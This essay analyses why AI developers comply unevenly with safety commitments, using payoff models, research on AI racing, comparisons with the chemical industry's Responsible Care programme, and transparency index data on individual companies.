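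The speed of change in AI is a better argument against writing technical details into a statute than against setting a minimum standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes letting a federal agency update which companies the law covers and what they must report. It also wants the agency to start formal standard-setting and to act in an emergency, because SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found. New York's original bill would have barred models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, but the state dropped that ban when it aligned its act with California's.

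Without waiting for a scientific breakthrough, a law could require developers to finish their dangerous-capability tests before wide internal use, name the person who can stop a release, define every threshold precisely enough for two auditors to reach the same answer, and keep existing commitments in force until an outsider has reviewed any change to them. These rules would have clarified most of the disputes over Google's and OpenAI's conduct, and faster progress would not make them obsolete.

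Limits on danger itself are harder to set, because an accounting-style board would know no better than a legislature what rate of successful jailbreaks is acceptable. For now, the board could base a minimum standard on what the better developers already achieve, as FAR.AI does for safeguards, and raise it as methods improve. That standard would identify companies that lag behind their peers, but it would offer no protection if the whole industry's methods were inadequate.

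## Why some developers comply more than others

A minimum standard would show which developers lag behind their peers, but the best way to make them catch up depends on why they lag. Penalties would help if competition is the main cause. If companies differ mostly in how much they publish, better reporting could close much of the gap.

The evidence for every explanation is weak. The main comparisons each cover between 9 and 16 companies, many of which appear in more than one comparison, and they show only correlations. With samples this small, one unusual company can create or remove a pattern.

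### Why breaking a safety standard can pay

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to follow a costly safety standard. The payoffs below are invented and stand for profit after all costs.

| | B complies | B does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 4, B gets 12 |
| A does not comply | A gets 12, B gets 4 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

If B complies, A earns 12 by breaking the standard and 10 by following it. If B breaks it, A earns 7 by doing the same and 4 by complying. A therefore earns more by breaking the standard, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both break it and earn 7 each, although each would earn 10 if both complied.

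Suppose a regulator punishes breaches. If the rival complies, a penalty above 2 makes compliance A's better choice, because 12 minus the penalty is then less than 10. If the rival breaks the standard, the penalty has to be above 3 to bring A's 7 below 4, so any penalty that large makes compliance the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty between 2 and 3, each developer complies only if it expects the other to, so reliable information about a rival's conduct could help as much as a larger fine.

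The relevant penalty is the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If each point is worth $100 million (again an invented figure), the expected penalty must exceed $300 million.

| Chance that a breach leads to a fine | The fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $300 million |
| 50% | $600 million |
| 10% | $3 billion |
| 2% | $15 billion |

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be far too small to deter the company in this example, even if the state caught every breach. In Europe, a company with yearly sales of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which is enough only if the chance of paying it is above 50%. Audits and protection for whistleblowers raise that chance, so they can partly replace very large fines. California's penalty is better compared with what a company gains from a breach, which may be much less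 than the $730 billion value of OpenAI that Gallagher uses.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Developers could try to escape the trap without a regulator by each promising to comply as long as the other does. This can work if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each round's payoff counts 80% as much as the previous round's, and neither developer ever complies again once either notices a breach. A developer that breaks the standard earns 12 a round until its rival notices and 7 a round afterward. With these numbers, complying yields more if the rival would notice within four rounds, while cheating yields more if the rival would need five.

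The arrangement is also fragile if a third developer has promised nothing. One careless release by that developer can free A and B to drop their safeguards without breaking their promises, as can happen under the frameworks that measure risk against competitors. Conditional promises therefore tend to give the least careful developer the most influence over everyone else. If A and B each judge for themselves whether the third developer's model is dangerous, suspicion alone may be enough to free them.

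The usual reply is that unconditional promises are worse. In the game, a developer that complies alone gets 4 while its rival gets 12, and the rival can spend the difference on staff and computing power. Anthropic gave a version of this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. Gallagher recounts that Hermle and Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate limits on returns. Their argument is more persuasive than an explanation after the fact because they wrote it well before Anthropic's change.

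Competition gives developers a strong reason to avoid a long pause, but it can't be the main reason they differ widely on whether they publish a whistleblowing policy or name the person who can stop a release. Taking either step puts a company at almost no disadvantage to its competitors.

### What formal models and an experiment add

The simple game leaves out the possibility that a disaster could hurt both developers, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading firm's development gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

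In one model, two competing firms can either race at full speed or "pace", which means holding back when they are level so that safety can keep up. When the risk is low, only racing is stable, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing course alone. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are stable, so two identical industries could end up behaving quite differently. When the risk is high, only pacing is stable.

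As a rough example, suppose that profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both keep to the pace of safety. Under the model's formula, the slower pace leaves the firms better off only if racing carries the equivalent of at least a 10% yearly risk of disaster. Below that, even two firms that trusted each other completely would prefer to race. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so they accept risks that most of the public would probably find intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint becomes easier if firms also care about the harm to society.

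The model also gives some support for holding back alone, because a firm that pauses can benefit from its rival's own wish to avoid disaster. Pausing therefore doesn't always hand the lead to someone reckless. But pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new abilities until release, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is a realistic worry, since developers use AI models internally before releasing them.

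*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises earlier models in which a large reward for arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe, and in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cautions that existing models mostly assume a winner-takes-all arms race. Joint testing, or an agreement to share extraordinary profits, could favour cooperation instead. Several developers currently sell competing AI models, so the winner-takes-all assumption is at least doubtful for today's market.

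The direct evidence on behaviour comes from people, not companies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised their own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

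The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players chose unsafe moves about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to move unsafely after their opponent had done so. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain, as it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. These later findings need to be replicated. Players also risked only a private setback, unlike a company whose mistake could harm everyone.

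Competition probably explains why promises to pause are weak across the industry, but it explains less about why some developers do better than others, since they all compete in much the same market. Trailing the leaders seems to explain only some of the differences. It may lead developers to cut more corners, which would fit the low grades of xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek on the AI Safety Index. But Cohere, Naver and IBM aren't leaders in capability either, and Cohere and Naver have published safety frameworks, while IBM is the most open company on the transparency index.

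### The Frontier Model Forum

The clearest divide in the White House study is between companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and those that do not. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in July 2023, the same month they made their commitments to the White House, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to Wang and colleagues, these six companies averaged 74% on the commitments, and the other ten averaged 41%. Members did slightly worse than non-members on the transparency index, where the five that Wan and colleagues scored averaged 38 points and the other eight companies averaged 42.

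Both results can hold because the two studies measure different things. The White House commitments cover areas the Forum also works on, such as red-teaming and sharing information about risks. The Forum has also published technical reports meant partly to help companies keep their voluntary commitments. About a third of the transparency index concerns the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, where Forum members did considerably worse than the rest. They did slightly better on what happens after release, where a large company can assign staff to write usage and privacy policies.

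Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers might be secretive about what goes into their models because copyright lawsuits make it risky to describe training data, and because a company may see its computing power as a competitive advantage. They also suspect that these developers want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top.

None of this shows that joining the Forum improves a company's conduct. Wang and colleagues awarded one of the 30 indicators, sharing information on risks, largely on the basis of Forum membership, which accounts for about 3 of the 34 percentage points in the White House gap. A bigger problem is that all six members were also among the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments, so the effect of membership is hard to separate from that of signing early. The seventh, Inflection AI, scored 37%, much like the companies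 that signed later. This suggests that signing early is probably not enough by itself, though it is only one company. Wealth may also explain part of the gap, since the six members include some of the richest firms in the world.

The Forum's members don't all disclose the same things either. OpenAI and Anthropic got the same result on 85 of the transparency index's 100 indicators, but Meta matched each of the other members on fewer than 70. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

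### What a voluntary programme did for the chemical industry

A careful AI developer has some reason to worry about a careless one, because a disaster at either could turn the public against both. American chemical companies were in this position in the 1980s. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash compared trade associations' environmental codes and found that such codes have emerged only in industries that people distrust or consider unsafe.

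AI companies' safety frameworks have much the same design as Responsible Care, a programme that the chemical industry's main association created in 1989 and made all its members adopt. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no members for falling short.

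King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme's members became cleaner. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level expected for a plant of its size and industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, though the researchers acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. They found no sign that the programme sped up its members' progress between 1990 and 1996. Members improved more slowly than non-members in the basic analysis, and a stricter analysis that allowed for lasting differences between firms found no significant effect.

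When careful and careless companies all carry the same label, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart and put pressure on the bad ones. King and Lenox call this danger a "smoke screen". The label can still benefit the industry. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after the programme began. The programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation better than it reduced pollution.

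The record on accidents is more encouraging. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered almost 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that the programme made accidents at members' plants less likely. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If the same holds for AI, voluntary programmes should work best for failures that drive away a developer's customers, and worst for catastrophes that mostly harm strangers.

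The chemical association made third-party certification mandatory in 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied the effect at 1,136 facilities and found no statistically significant change in accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study may have missed a modest improvement, but it gives reason to doubt that audits are enough.

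Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* concludes that effective programmes combine impartial checks with outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation. The American nuclear industry had both. Its association of plant operators twice sent the federal regulator its assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown.

Unlike Responsible Care, the Frontier Model Forum hasn't attracted the weakest performers, since xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek were all outside it when Wan and colleagues compared the companies. The problem of companies signing up to hide poor performance is easier to see in documents that almost any developer can sign. Mistral, which ranks last on the AI Safety Index, has signed several.

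### Companies that sell to businesses

The transparency index allows a rough test of several other explanations. The averages below use its 13 company scores. The last column leaves out IBM because its score of 95 is more than twice the overall average.

| Groups compared | Average scores | Gap | Gap without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells mainly to businesses (4) and all others (9) | 68.0 and 28.6 | 39.4 | 30.4 |
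| Wrote its own report for the index (7) and did not (6) | 54.1 and 25.0 | 29.1 | 22.3 |
| Main model has downloadable weights (5) and does not (8) | 50.0 and 34.9 | 15.1 | 3.9 |
| Signed at least part of the EU code (8) and did not (5) | 45.0 and 33.8 | 11.2 | 4.1 |
| Based in the US (9) and elsewhere (4) | 43.0 and 35.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| Established technology firm (6) and start-up (7) | 41.0 and 40.4 | 0.6 | Start-ups lead by 10.2 |

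The largest gap is between companies with different business models, and most of it remains when IBM is excluded. Wan and colleagues offer a sensible explanation. A company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it may ask what data went into the model and how the developer tested it. Ordinary chatbot users have little use for that information.

All four business-focused companies also wrote their own reports for the index, which tends to raise a score. But Google, Meta and OpenAI did too, and they averaged only 36, so report-writing doesn't explain most of the difference. However, the pattern depends on just three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. Amazon, the fourth, scored 39, below Google and Anthropic.

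Selling to businesses doesn't seem to make a developer more careful about severe risks. IBM never published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, and SaferAI gave Amazon's framework a score of only 18%. Business customers probably ask about copyright and reliability much more often than about biological weapons.

### Location and law

Mistral's last place in the Future of Life Institute's ranking is weak evidence of whether European enforcement works, because the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI rules on frontier models. The institute calls the result "European dissonance", because Europe leads in regulating AI. But the rules depend on where a company offers its models, not where it has its headquarters. They apply to OpenAI and Google as much as to Mistral, so they are no reason to expect Mistral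 to do better.

Chinese developers publish few voluntary promises, but those that offer chatbots to the public in China are legally required to file with the authorities and pass security assessments. The institute concluded that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own safety leadership. Alibaba and DeepSeek got the same result on 88 of the transparency index's 100 indicators, which fits this view. But outsiders may be unable to distinguish a company that tells its regulator a great deal from one that does little. Wan and colleagues also warn that their indicators may reflect Western ideas of accountability and miss other ways Chinese firms work with their government.

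Without IBM, the table provides almost no evidence of a difference between American and other companies. The higher average among signatories of the EU code is also weak evidence that the code works, because the code appeared midway through the research and Wan and colleagues doubt that it affected the scores.

There are better signs that law affects what companies write. Wan and colleagues credit the EU code with leading Google to add harmful manipulation to its safety framework. The Future of Life Institute reports that leading developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Regulators already expect companies to have a policy on forbidden uses, and every company on the transparency index discloses which uses of its model it forbids. By contrast, no company gives detailed figures on how much people use its main model.

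### Money, open weights and leaders' beliefs

Money seems to help less than one might expect. Wan and colleagues report averages of 46.4 for established technology firms and 35.6 for start-ups, but they seem to have counted xAI as a start-up, although their text lists it with the established firms. Moving xAI to the established group almost eliminates the gap, as the table shows. Writer and AI21 Labs are much smaller than Google or Meta but disclosed far more. Resources probably matter more for expensive work, such as building safeguards that withstand skilled attackers, than for publishing documents.

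Anyone who downloads a model's weights can see its size and structure, so releasing the weights automatically makes a developer more open. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned 75% of the points for basic information about the model, while Google, OpenAI and Amazon, which kept their weights private, earned none. But companies that release weights often disclose little else, and may say little about how they tested the model. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged about 30 overall, while IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release weights, averaged about 81.

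Leaders who take extreme risks seriously would presumably spend more on preventing them. The top and bottom of the AI Safety Index fit this pattern. Anthropic ranks first, and Mistral, whose leaders play down such risks, ranks last. But the link is partly circular, because one of the index's indicators is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Leaders' statements are also an unreliable guide to what their companies do. The institute found that reassuring statements from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. Z.ai's chief executive endorsed the call to ban superintelligence, but the company has published no safety framework.

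Wan and colleagues think that developers' own choices explain much of the variation. IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources behind its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none, so market conditions neither force companies to disclose such facts nor prevent them from doing so. This argument is convincing for transparency, but it doesn't explain why IBM chose to disclose and Mistral chose not to.

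### How much of the difference is only disclosure

Compliance may be uneven partly because some promises are vague. Two companies may both believe they have kept a commitment to "advance privacy" after doing very different things. Clearer wording makes a breach easier to see but doesn't prevent it. Eight signatories broke the Seoul promise to publish a framework, even though its wording was clear enough.

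Differences in reporting matter more. Companies that wrote their own reports for the transparency index scored about twice as high as those that left it to the researchers. Six of the indicators cover things that are public by nature, such as terms of use or downloadable weights, so writing a report gains a company little on them. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5. The companies that wrote reports seem to be more open, but the gap is much smaller than the one in total scores.

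Some companies probably also protected their model weights without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues found public evidence of security measures at only a handful of companies at the end of 2024. A year later, after the transparency index had included direct questions on the subject, 8 of its 13 companies disclosed such measures. The two studies cover different companies, and some may have improved their security in between, but Wan and colleagues attribute the better result to new disclosures that the index prompted.

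Companies are becoming less willing to report on their own transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies its researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. If that continues, differences between companies' scores will depend more on how much outsiders can find for themselves.
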